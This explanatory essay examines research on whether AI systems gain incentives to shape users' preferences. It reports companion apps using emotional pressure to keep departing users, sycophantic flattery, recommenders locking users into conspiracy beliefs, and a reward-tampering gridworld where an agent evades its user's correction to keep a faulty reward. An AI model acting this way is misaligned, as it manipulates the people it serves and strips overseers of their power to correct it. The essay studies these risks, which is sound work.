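High ratings create an incentive only if they are used in training. Developers often train a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and then reward the AI according to its predictions. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger selections of them. If the model favoured replies that take over the user's judgement,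 these should have become more common as the selection grew, but their frequency did not change much.

So the incentive in this test was weaker than the raw ratings suggest, but the preference model didn't protect users. Training directly on thumbs-ups, as Williams and colleagues did in simulation, would be riskier.

### Changing a belief and changing a want

Learning that a restaurant has closed changes where you want to eat tonight without changing your taste in food. Many of the ways a chatbot could affect people's wants similarly work by giving them new information, and it would be odd to count all of them as preference shaping.

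The best-known experiments on chatbots and persuasion concern beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines experiments in which people describe a conspiracy theory they believe and their reasons for believing it, and an AI replies with counter-evidence. These dialogues reduce belief in the theory. To find out why, the researchers told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange to others as a debate, and gave others a single message instead of a dialogue. A control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Reducing belief in a conspiracy theory is roughly the opposite of what the AI did to Bob, and if the evidence is accurate, few designers would object if people's wants changed as a result.

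Moral judgements are harder to explain in this way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how immoral the conduct in four short stories was and how much punishment it deserved. A short conversation with a chatbot could make their judgements more lenient or more severe. The changes were larger two weeks later than they had been at first, so participants weren't just being agreeable to the chatbot while it was there. But a judgement about a story isn't the same as a preference about one's own life. Some participants may also have heard a good argument they hadn't thought of, and the effect of that could plausibly grow over time.

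*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people care about in general. In each of three rounds of a preregistered study, 200 adults read a dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their values. In the second round, most first talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers introduced as a thinking partner. The rest read a fixed answer composed from the same three chatbots' replies. Talking with a chatbot temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus.

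Because the comparison group also read AI-written text, the experiment isolates the effect of conversation and may miss any effect of the text itself. Changes in people's general priorities faded in this experiment, whereas changes in how people judged a particular act lasted for weeks in the moral-judgement study. An AI might therefore have to keep talking to people to keep their general values where it had moved them, though confirming this difference would require testing both kinds of change in the same people.

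In both experiments, chatbots affected people in the way preference shaping would require. But nobody used those changes to train the chatbots, so the experiments don't show an incentive to shape preferences.

### Keeping people who have said goodbye

In its emotional-contagion experiment, published in 2014, Facebook changed the emotional content of people's feeds and found only a very small effect on the emotional tone of what they then wrote. Today's companion apps have more ways to affect mood, because they talk to one person at a time and can respond to what that person has just said.

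*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play a human user for four exchanges, then sent one of a set of standard farewells. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving.

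| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. In some replies, the AI complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that it would suffer or hinted at something the user would miss. In about one in eight manipulative replies, it pretended to hold the user back by force.

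Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and unlike the other five it sold no premium extras at the time. It gave no manipulative replies in 200, so its true rate is probably below 2%. This fits the idea that apps manipulate users because they earn money from attention. But Flourish is only one app, and we can't tell from the audit why the others replied as they did. The researchers talked to popular role-play characters on several of those apps, and some of these characters may be clingy because their creators wrote them that way.

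De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a friendly farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those whose AI said it wanted to say one more thing first stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those whose AI pleaded that it existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds. All five manipulative replies in the study made people stay longer.

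Part of this is ordinary manners, since "one more thing" invites a response in any conversation and "take care" ends it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 43% of the users were being polite and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who were told there was one more thing were more curious than those who got a plain goodbye, at about 68 out of 100 against 51. Both groups rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at about 57, so the extra time didn't come from extra enjoyment. The AI had given the first group a small new want, to hear what it was going to say, which it could easily satisfy. This is closer to preference shaping than to direct hedonic intervention, though on a scale of minutes. It wouldn't raise the score on a hedonic target that measured feelings accurately, but it would on one that used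 time in the app as a sign of happiness.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange and said whether they would stop using an app that replied that way. The pleading and the pretend force put them off strongly, but the curiosity hook didn't put them off at all, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that optimised for long-term use would have a reason to drop the crude tactics and keep the curiosity hook, which worked best. The experiments show that these replies affect people's behaviour, and they give some reason to think companies have an incentive to use them, but they don't show that any app learned its replies by being trained for engagement.

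### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

An hour-long experiment can't show how talking to an AI every day affects someone. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month and measured both what they felt and what they wanted.

The researchers altered a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a *steering vector*, a pattern they could add to the model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The trait was relationship-seeking, which meant being warm and funny, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing interest in getting closer to the user. A multiplier $\lambda$ set the strength, from $-1$ (cold and formal) to $+1$ (very warm). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every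 weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person got, whether that person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and the researchers questioned them again about a month later.

The table shows how people who had a relationship-seeking model ($\lambda$ above 0) differed from those who had a relationship-avoiding one ($\lambda$ below 0).

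| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | about +11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | about +4 points |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 points (no reliable difference) |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
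| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (no reliable difference) |

People found the warm versions more appealing at first, but the appeal faded as they got used to them. People with cold versions gradually came to like theirs more. The improvement in mood also faded. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew in every group, and somewhat faster with the warmer models. By the end, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking AI thought they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect in the separate trial.

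Kirk and colleagues read this as the separation of wanting from liking that Berridge found in rats. The comparison is useful but loose. Their main measure of wanting is whether people agree that they feel sad that the conversations are over, and sadness is a feeling rather than a motivation to act. Much of the rise in this measure came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. The study also paid people to turn up, so their attendance is weak evidence of how much they wanted to.

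The researchers did include one test of behaviour. At the end, participants could spend some extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Those who did were much sadder about parting. But relationship-seeking models got no more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones on average, partly because an unusual number of people said goodbye to the coldest version. (Nearly 16% of those people felt worse afterwards.)

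Wanting and liking also did not separate in every participant. They rose together in 45% of participants, while in 23% wanting rose and liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that one more person will show this second pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal rather than political. The first estimate comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

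The rise in future demand is the clearest evidence here of an effect on preferences. People's liking was falling at the time, which counts against the innocent explanation that they had tried something new and discovered they liked it. After a month, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with the colder models. They had acquired a slightly stronger wish for something a company can supply cheaply, and a preference target would count each satisfaction of that wish as a gain. This is a weak version of Parfit's drug, since six points on a 100-point scale is far from a craving.

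An AI with a hedonic target would have less to gain. If it optimises over a long horizon, it gains little from a lift of 2.5 points that fades within weeks, unless it can stop people from getting used to things. This is poor evidence that today's chatbots could game a hedonic target, because they affect feelings through conversation and the effects are small and don't last.

The trial also provides indirect evidence about incentives. Developers usually collect ratings after short, isolated conversations, which is when the relationship-seeking models had their biggest advantage. Training on such ratings would favour these models even though their advantage shrinks by more than half within a month. People found a setting of about $\lambda=0.5$ most appealing and $\lambda=1$ off-putting, so the training wouldn't favour the warmest possible model. People also became most attached at about 0.5.

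The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a $\lambda$ of about 0.3. The increase is consistent with ratings pushing models in this direction, but companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

A newer trial points the same way on preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned personal topics to some, non-personal topics to others, and let the rest choose. At the start, participants said whether they would talk to an AI, a human or both in various situations, including when they had a personal problem. Emotional support from the AI was better only when people had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences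 either way. The researchers had designed the trial partly for other purposes, so this finding deserves a test of its own. If it holds up, a designer couldn't treat a growing preference for an AI's support as a sign that the support was helping.

Attachments of this kind may also outlast the behaviour that encouraged them. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, note that OpenAI called the model's persona "overly flattering or agreeable", and suggest that it may have led people to form deeper connections than its developers intended. They studied people who have companions on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, using nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews.

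These communities reacted angrily online when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. People told Lee and colleagues that changes by the companies disrupted their relationships more than disapproval from friends or the public. Some wrote instructions to bring back their companion's old manner, and others moved it to a different platform. These users are unusually committed, and nobody can tell from their accounts whether flattery caused the attachment. But a developer who removes a model's flattery will frustrate some of the people attached to it, which would count as a loss under a preference target.

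## Fixing preferences in advance

A preference target counts the frustration of users who lose a flattering chatbot, even if the flattery created their attachment. A designer can avoid this by scoring the whole future by the preferences people have before the AI acts. If $P_0$ is the set of preferences a person starts with, the score is $S(P_0,W)$ instead of $S(P,W)$. An AI could still get Ann to crave her banana, but that wouldn't raise the score, because in $P_0$ she wants an apple and she still doesn't have one.

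### Clara's scores with fixed preferences

In the table below, F measures how far each option satisfies the preferences the novelist Clara had before the AI acted. H and P are the scores from earlier for her pleasure and for how far each option satisfies the preferences she has afterwards. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | H | P | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help her write | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Make her want only what she has | 5 | 10 | 3 |
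| Stimulate pleasure against her wishes | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Supply the drug | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Helping Clara and stimulating her brain both leave her preferences unchanged, so F equals P for these two options. If the AI makes her want only what she has, the novel stays unfinished and F is just 3. The drug scores lowest, because Clara originally wanted to finish the novel and didn't want to become an addict. An AI that maximises F therefore helps her write, which no mixture of H and P would have made it do.

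Suppose the designer also cares whether Clara enjoys herself, and adds pleasure back with weight $w$. The score is then $wH+(1-w)F$, which gives:

- helping: $8-2w$
- the altered want: $3+2w$
- stimulation: $2+8w$
- the drug: $1+8w$

Helping scores highest when $w$ is below 0.6, and stimulation scores highest above that. The drug used to score highest at almost every weight, but now it scores one point less than stimulation at every weight. So the repair works against preference shaping, but it doesn't protect the hedonic half of the target, because the AI can still produce Clara's feelings directly by acting on her brain.

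The threshold is as high as 0.6 only because the pleasure scale stops at 10. Stimulation scores higher when the pleasure it adds, times $w$, exceeds the satisfaction it removes, times $1-w$, which here means $4w>6(1-w)$. If the AI could give Clara ten times as much pleasure and the scale had room for it, the condition would be $94w>6(1-w)$, and stimulation would score higher at any weight above 0.06.

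### Wei Dai's three targets

When the target covers a whole population, a designer must also decide whose preferences to fix, and the population changes as people are born and die. Wei Dai works through three versions of the target in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* (January 2010).

$U$ counts everyone who ever exists in a given history of the world, so an AI can raise its score by replacing people or persuading them to change their preferences. $U'$ counts only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision, so creating contented people adds nothing to the score.

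But the set of people who exist changes from one decision to the next. Suppose that everyone alive today wants a certain forest left standing, and the AI predicts that their great-grandchildren will want houses there. By today's $U'$, felling the forest is bad. In a hundred years, $U'$ will count the great-grandchildren instead, and the AI will fell the forest. An AI that can examine and change its own workings would foresee this. By its present standard, it would do better to replace $U'$ with a new target, $U''$, that permanently counts only the people who existed at the moment of the rewrite.

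The AI is now consistent, but Wei Dai doubts that this is the right outcome. The whole future would depend on the preferences of whoever was alive at an arbitrary moment, and he presumes that few utilitarians would accept that.

The commenter Mitchell_Porter denied, in a reply to Wei Dai's post, that a well-programmed AI would rewrite itself at all. $U'$ and $U''$ are different functions, and "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function changes over time. The objection is fair for an AI that judges each period by the value $U'$ will have then. But such an AI has a reason to influence who will be alive later and what they will want, which is the problem $U'$ was meant to solve.

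The best reply is to accept $U''$. A commenter, wedrifid, pointed out that many people alive today care about future people, so an AI that served only today's preferences would look after future people too, as far as today's people want it to. Another commenter, Kutta, added that designers needn't write future people or animals into the target, because present people's preferences already include them. If today's people would like their great-grandchildren to decide about the forest, an AI following $U''$ would let them.

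This reply largely meets Wei Dai's objection if people are generous enough, but the form of their generosity matters a lot. If they want their descendants to get whatever those descendants turn out to want, an AI can satisfy that wish by making the descendants want something easy to provide. The AI then still has an incentive to shape preferences, even though its target is fixed. To remove that incentive, today's people must also want their descendants to form their preferences without interference, and want this strongly enough that the AI can't gain by interfering.

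Wei Dai looked to the economist Robin Hanson's approach, which counts the preferences of past, future and merely possible people. But giving every possible set of preferences equal weight achieves nothing, because each set is cancelled out by its exact opposite. Hanson replied that the preferences of existing creatures would break the tie, which gives existing preferences a special role. He also warned that anyone who excludes possible creatures may then exclude future people, then animals, and eventually everyone except the project's own team and their friends. Anyone who fixes preferences at a particular date needs to explain why they chose that date.

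### Judging the future through earlier people

Hibbard made a similar proposal to address hedonic intervention, after conceding that his original AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. In his new design, one system first observes people for a period its designers choose and learns a model of the world detailed enough to simulate each person's answers to questions. A second system then acts in the world, evaluating possible futures by questioning the simulated people.

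One could simply ask the simulated Clara of 2040 how well things are going for her, on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the AI has operated on her brain in the meantime, she may answer 1 whatever her life is like. Hibbard's solution is to put the question to Clara as she was at the end of the observation period. This earlier Clara explores an interactive simulation of 2040, with pictures and sound, and gives it a mark. In symbols, the AI replaces

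$$u_d(z')(h_d(z')) \quad\text{with}\quad u_d(z_m)(h_d(z'))$$

where $h_d(z')$ is what happens to person $d$ in the future $z'$. The bracket straight after $u_d$ shows which version of the person does the judging, and $z_m$ is the state of the model at the end of the observation period. Altering Clara after that date can't change her mark for any given future.

The AI averages the marks of everyone alive at the start, so it gains nothing by creating people who are easier to please. Parents or guardians give marks on behalf of small children. The earlier Clara may still misjudge a life she has only toured, much as Heathwood's diner doesn't want to try a cuisine he would love.

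Hibbard expects people to become richer and better educated by their own choice, and their values to change as they do. He thinks it would be a "catastrophe" if AI systems then ran the world to serve the old values, and he asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today. So his AI periodically updates its model of people and uses the people in the updated model as its judges. The existing judges could decide by consensus whether to admit new kinds of beings. Updating is part of the AI's definition, so the AI doesn't use its present values to decide whether an update is worthwhile.

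### Whether the AI would accept an update

Stuart Armstrong had suggested something close to this under Wei Dai's post, calling it a "simple hack". The AI would judge each decision by its effect on people's current preferences, and ignore any effect on what those preferences become. It would decide whether to industrialise a tribe based on what the tribe wants now. If it went ahead, it would then serve the tribe's new preferences. One commenter asked what would keep such an AI from rewriting itself to serve the current preferences permanently. Another noted that someone the AI had frozen to save their life might have no current preferences to serve. Armstrong conceded that the hack didn't work in that simple form.

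Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the danger of a self-rewrite depends on how the AI plans. They study an AI whose user may later correct its reward function. An ordinary AI maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ are the reward function's settings at that step. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the AI at step $k$ instead judges every future state by the reward function it has now, maximising $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$.

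Their example is a small grid on which an AI can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the AI passes by. The AI can also step on squares that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1.

| How the AI plans | What happens to the reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | The AI sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
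| Uses its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | The AI avoids the user and keeps the faulty function | Rocks |
| Uses its current function, and plans as if it would go on following it | The user corrects it | Diamonds |

The AI that avoids the user reasons as Wei Dai's does: it knows that a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks, which is bad by its current standard, so it prevents the correction. The AI in the last row has no reason to resist or seek a correction, because its plans don't account for how its behavior would change. So Armstrong's hack can work if the AI plans this way. Everitt and colleagues don't say everyone should build such an AI. A designer who worries more about accidental damage to the reward function may prefer an AI that protects it.

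Their result holds only if the reward depends on the state of the world rather than on the later settings of the reward function, and the function is "private", meaning that it can't directly affect the world. If other agents could read the function, for example, an AI might change it to convince them that the AI was willing to cooperate.

People act on their preferences, so human preferences aren't private in this sense. If Clara loses interest in her novel, she will stop writing it. An AI that serves her original wish to finish it therefore has a reason to keep her interested, even though her later interest doesn't count toward the score. Fixing a person's preferences removes the direct reward for changing them, but an AI may still have a reason to control what the person does.

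Everitt and colleagues also describe an AI that treats the user's intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and learns about it from feedback. Under similar conditions, its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This would usually be welcome, though the AI might learn faster by interrogating people by force. It may also ignore a correction that it wrongly takes to be uninformative. Another difficulty is that people's preferences can change. If Clara gives up novels for gardening, an AI that assumes she has always wanted the same thing must either conclude that she never much cared for novels or dismiss the gardening as an error.

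### Holding people to their old preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines fixed preferences in the same step-by-step model that it uses for real-time evaluation. In that model, *initial evaluation* maximises:

$$U_{\mathrm{IR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The only change from real-time evaluation is that $\theta_0$, the person's cognitive state at the start, replaces $\theta_t$.

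This protects Bob if the AI learns his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one when the AI learns them, the same rewards give very different totals over ten steps.

| Bob at the start | AI always influences him | AI always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −1,000 | 100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 1,000 | −1,000 |

In the second row, the AI keeps feeding Bob conspiracy theories, although he would return to his natural state if it stopped. If he somehow returned to that state anyway and begged the AI to leave him alone, it would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues use the term *lock-in* for an AI keeping a single person in a state they would otherwise have left. They adapted it from a term for the danger that advanced AI might freeze the values of a whole society.

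Lock-in can also happen from a more ordinary starting point. In another of their examples, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot whose developers learned his preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. They then trained the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over long conversations. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was going to start questioning them.

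The cooking game shows how an AI might prevent a change in preferences. Under initial evaluation, the robot blocks the onions rather than the plates, which it gained by blocking under real-time evaluation. Suppose the person cares only about plates at first, wanders into the far corner of the kitchen, and decides to bring back an onion because it will improve the team's score. Delivering one onion would move their preferences halfway towards onions, and they would then deliver fewer plates. The robot therefore has an incentive to stop them from picking it up, which would keep them from finding out that they might enjoy delivering onions. It has this incentive even if the onion would have raised the reward at that moment.

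The robot has an influence incentive here too, but it gains by stopping a new preference from forming rather than by making Ann want her banana.

### When serving the old preference changes the person

An AI that serves someone's old preferences can also push the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose one great ambition is to be a poet, even though he understands that poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it, and by his new preferences every step of that life is worth −10.

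The AI would leave Derek alone under real-time evaluation, but under initial evaluation it would encourage him to become a poet forever, because it serves the preferences he had when he held that ambition. Carroll and colleagues point out that nothing limits how bad this can get, since changing the −10 to −1,000 would not change the best policy under initial evaluation.

A defender of fixed preferences could say that Derek knew poetry wouldn't make him happy and wanted it anyway, so the AI has done what he asked. That defence is reasonable for the first few months, but much less convincing after twenty years, when Derek, the only person who ever wanted this life, no longer wants it and the AI is still urging him on.

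Carroll and colleagues illustrate the mechanism more clearly with another example, which they admit is rather implausible. A man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and his reward is −1. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. By his original preferences the reward is now 0, which is perfect. By his new ones it is −5, since he is anxious and still drinks less than he wants. The AI can affect how much he drinks only through his own aims, so it has to change his preferences to satisfy his original ones.

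Initial evaluation also handles clickbait badly. Users like clickbait until it lets them down, and the score doesn't count their later disillusionment, so the best policy is to serve clickbait at every step. Under real-time evaluation with a long enough horizon, the policy mostly served ordinary news.

Periodic re-learning, as Hibbard proposes, would help some of these people. If the AI asked Derek again after a year, he would say he hated being a poet, and it would stop encouraging him. But re-learning wouldn't help Bob much. The AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories, which keep him a conspiracy theorist, so he would usually ask for more. Only if he happened to recover shortly before the AI re-learned his preferences would it leave him alone from then on. Carroll and colleagues doubt that retraining is enough for this reason. Asking more often removes outdated preferences from the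 target sooner, but it also sooner adds any preferences the AI has changed since it last asked.

The designer might instead fix an *idealised* preference, such as what Bob would want if he knew more and thought more clearly. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. Fixing an idealised preference could free Bob if a better-informed Bob would reject the theories. But nobody can put Bob into the ideal state and ask him. In an older, related idea, the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, that state includes omniscience. The AI would have to infer the ideal from what the actual Bob says and does. That requires assumptions about which of his choices are mistakes, since the same behaviour may reflect a strange preference or an ordinary one pursued badly. Much of what the AI concludes he "really" wants would then depend on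 those assumptions. Carroll and colleagues add that an idealised preference, once fixed, can still lead an AI to push the actual person away from it, as happened to Derek.

### Why existing preferences might come first

Someone who wants to fix preferences in advance needs a reason to rank Derek's ambition above his later misery, or at least to rank existing preferences above those an AI would create. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a good test case, because the changed person isn't miserable. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. He can take a pill that would make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he knows it would increase his lifetime well-being. Michael St Jules changes the new tastes to a happy obsession with reading science, so that one can't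 reject the pill merely out of contempt for television.

St Jules thinks taking the pill would be worse for Arneson if he prefers not to. He grants that people are often wrong about what is good for them, but says that in ordinary cases they overlook something they already care about or will come to care about anyway. A smoker who gives no thought to lung disease, for instance, will mind it very much when he has it. If Arneson refuses the pill, the contented reader of science he would have become never exists, so nobody's wishes go unmet, whereas forcing the pill on him would override wishes he already has. On this view, which St Jules calls *preference-affecting*, it is good to satisfy preferences but not good in itself to create satisfied ones. It applies to a single life the rule Fehige proposed for whole populations.

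One could also object to the pill because manipulating people is wrong, whatever it does for their welfare. St Jules finds this odd as a full explanation. If the pill is better for Arneson, a rule against manipulating people forbids us to do what is best for him, and a rule about our own conduct gives us no reason to stop somebody else from drugging him. Arneson himself thinks the lives with and without the pill may not be comparable. He thinks that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. But then we would have no reason, for the friend's sake, to prevent the accident.

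St Jules appeals to the principle that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. One of his readers raised the good objection that this doesn't specify when they must hold those wishes. If only their wishes at the moment of decision matter, we must ignore changes of mind that we know are coming whatever we do. If what matters is the wishes they would have if we did nothing, we would have no reason to warn a man who is about to swallow Arneson's pill because he thinks it's a sweet, since without a warning he will be glad to have taken it.

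St Jules replied that he wasn't wholly committed to the principle, and that the important thing is not to let new preferences outweigh the ones they replace. This is a good reason to deny an AI credit for cravings it has manufactured. It's a much weaker reason to fix everybody's preferences at one date, since it doesn't rule out counting preferences that people would develop without the AI. The conspiracy theorist Bob would return to his natural state if the AI did nothing, so by this argument the objections he would have after recovering should count, even though he doesn't hold them yet.

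## Limiting how far an AI may move preferences

If Bob would recover from his conspiracy theories once the AI left him alone, a designer can count the objections he would have after recovering, and doesn't need to fix his preferences as of a particular date. The designer lets preferences change, but either gives the AI no credit for its part in the change or penalises it for that part. Both methods require an estimate of what people would have come to want without the AI.

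### What people would want without the AI

The usual baseline is a policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, that always does nothing. In the step-by-step model, where $\theta_t$ is a person's cognitive state at step $t$, natural preference change is the distribution

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

What people want depends partly on chance, so their preferences are represented by a probability distribution. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a policy influences a person if it changes this distribution in any way, for better or worse.

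The baseline is simple for Bob because the example stipulates that he recovers when the AI does nothing. In real cases, it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. If a news feed showed Bob an empty page, he would probably open a different feed. A chatbot that never replies to someone who writes to it in distress is hardly neutral. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and says designers should be especially cautious about influence where they can't say what inaction would mean.

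### Learning how tastes move

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked out how a company might apply this idea to a system that recommends content. Their paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, came out two years before the paper about Bob. The recommender shows a user a list of items, and the user picks one. The vectors $u_t$ and $x_t$ represent the user's preferences at step $t$ and the item they pick. The item's value to the user is $x_t^{\top}u_t$, which is high when the two vectors point the same way.

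The company records the lists it showed people and what they picked, but not what they wanted. So the researchers train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from past lists and picks. They combine this estimate with an assumed rule for how people choose (mostly items they value, with some randomness), and adjust the network until the two together predict the real picks.

Researchers can use the trained network to test a new recommender before any real person uses it. They draw a list from the new recommender, let the network pick an item as the user might, add that pick to the history and repeat. After many runs, they can estimate how the user's preferences would change.

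This isn't enough if an earlier recommender has already changed a user like Bob, because the simulation would start from his changed preferences. The researchers therefore train more networks to infer a user's original preferences from their later picks, then simulate the same period with a different recommender.

Next, the designers list some *safe shifts*, meaning changes in preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful. Carroll and colleagues use two. One is no change at all, and the other is the change that would happen if the recommender chose its lists at random. They would have liked to know how preferences would develop in a user who could see and digest everything available, but nobody can collect data on such a person, so random lists stand in for natural change. The distance between the new recommender's effect and a safe shift is

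$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what the user would have wanted under the safe shift. Suppose Bob now values a conspiracy video at 9 but would have valued it at 1 after random lists. Each time he picks such a video, it adds 8 to $D$.

The last step is to train a recommender that pays for this distance. Let $r$, $r_0$ and $r_n$ be the value of the same picks according to the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Subtracting both distances from $r$, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, gives

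$$r-\lambda_1(r-r_0)-\lambda_2(r-r_n)=(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,r+\lambda_1 r_0+\lambda_2 r_n$$

The researchers weight the three terms equally, which means setting both penalties to one third. The recommender therefore does best by recommending items that the user would like in all three conditions.

The formula for $D$ compares preferences only over the items the user picks, so it can miss changes in other preferences. If a recommender made Bob lose interest in his family while showing him cookery videos that he would have enjoyed just as much without its influence, $D$ would be zero.

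### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, who shift their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy given what they expect to see. The simulation represents each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and all users start near the same direction. Users choose less randomly when their preferences point in either of two other directions, so a recommender can earn more engagement by moving them there. The researchers designed the simulation this way to give a recommender that looks far ahead a reason to shift users' preferences.

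Such a recommender, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of long-run reward), drove users' preferences to one spot. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The preferences of users who saw random lists stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite point. The table shows the value of users' picks over a whole run, for recommenders trained with perfect knowledge of how users change.

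| Picks judged by | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

On the total, unpenalised reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than the short-sighted recommender, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise this total. The rows are more informative, and show that without the penalty, users ended up with picks that their original selves would have found slightly worse than worthless. The penalty prevented that but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, though it could matter to a company that earns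 its money from engagement.

In practice a company would have to rely on the learned model of its users, so the researchers tested that too. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the harmful one's score. A recommender trained inside the model without a penalty had a true total of 3.36 and an estimated total of 7.17. The penalised recommender had a true total of 15.52 and an estimated total of 15.15. A safety check that is accurate for safe systems but scores an unsafe one far too high could mislead a company that sets a minimum score for release.

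The method also relies on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. When the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong rule, it still estimated preferences fairly well, and its predictions of users' choices got worse in a way a company could notice. But real people also change their minds when their beliefs about the world change, and the simulated users can't.

Experiments on real people have not yet tested safe shifts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory evidence that people change how they write prompts to get better results from a language model, and become less willing to use it after seeing it make mistakes. Both findings are reasons to be cautious about inferring preferences from behaviour. Someone who stops asking a chatbot for legal advice may want the advice as much as ever but have learned that the chatbot gets it wrong.

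The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues suggests a way to avoid modelling the baseline. If researchers randomly assigned some people to use a system and others to go without it, the second group's preferences would show how preferences change naturally. Everyone in that trial talked to an AI, so it compared two kinds of influence. But a comparison group gives only an average. It can't establish what Bob in particular would have wanted, and by the time the results are in, the system has already changed the people who used it.

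### Looking less far ahead

The short-sighted recommender did less harm than reinforcement learning without a penalty, so designers might limit how many steps ahead an AI looks. With a short enough horizon, the reward from converting Bob no longer makes up for the reward lost at the start. An AI also can't learn in training to influence someone in a way that takes more steps than it looks ahead.

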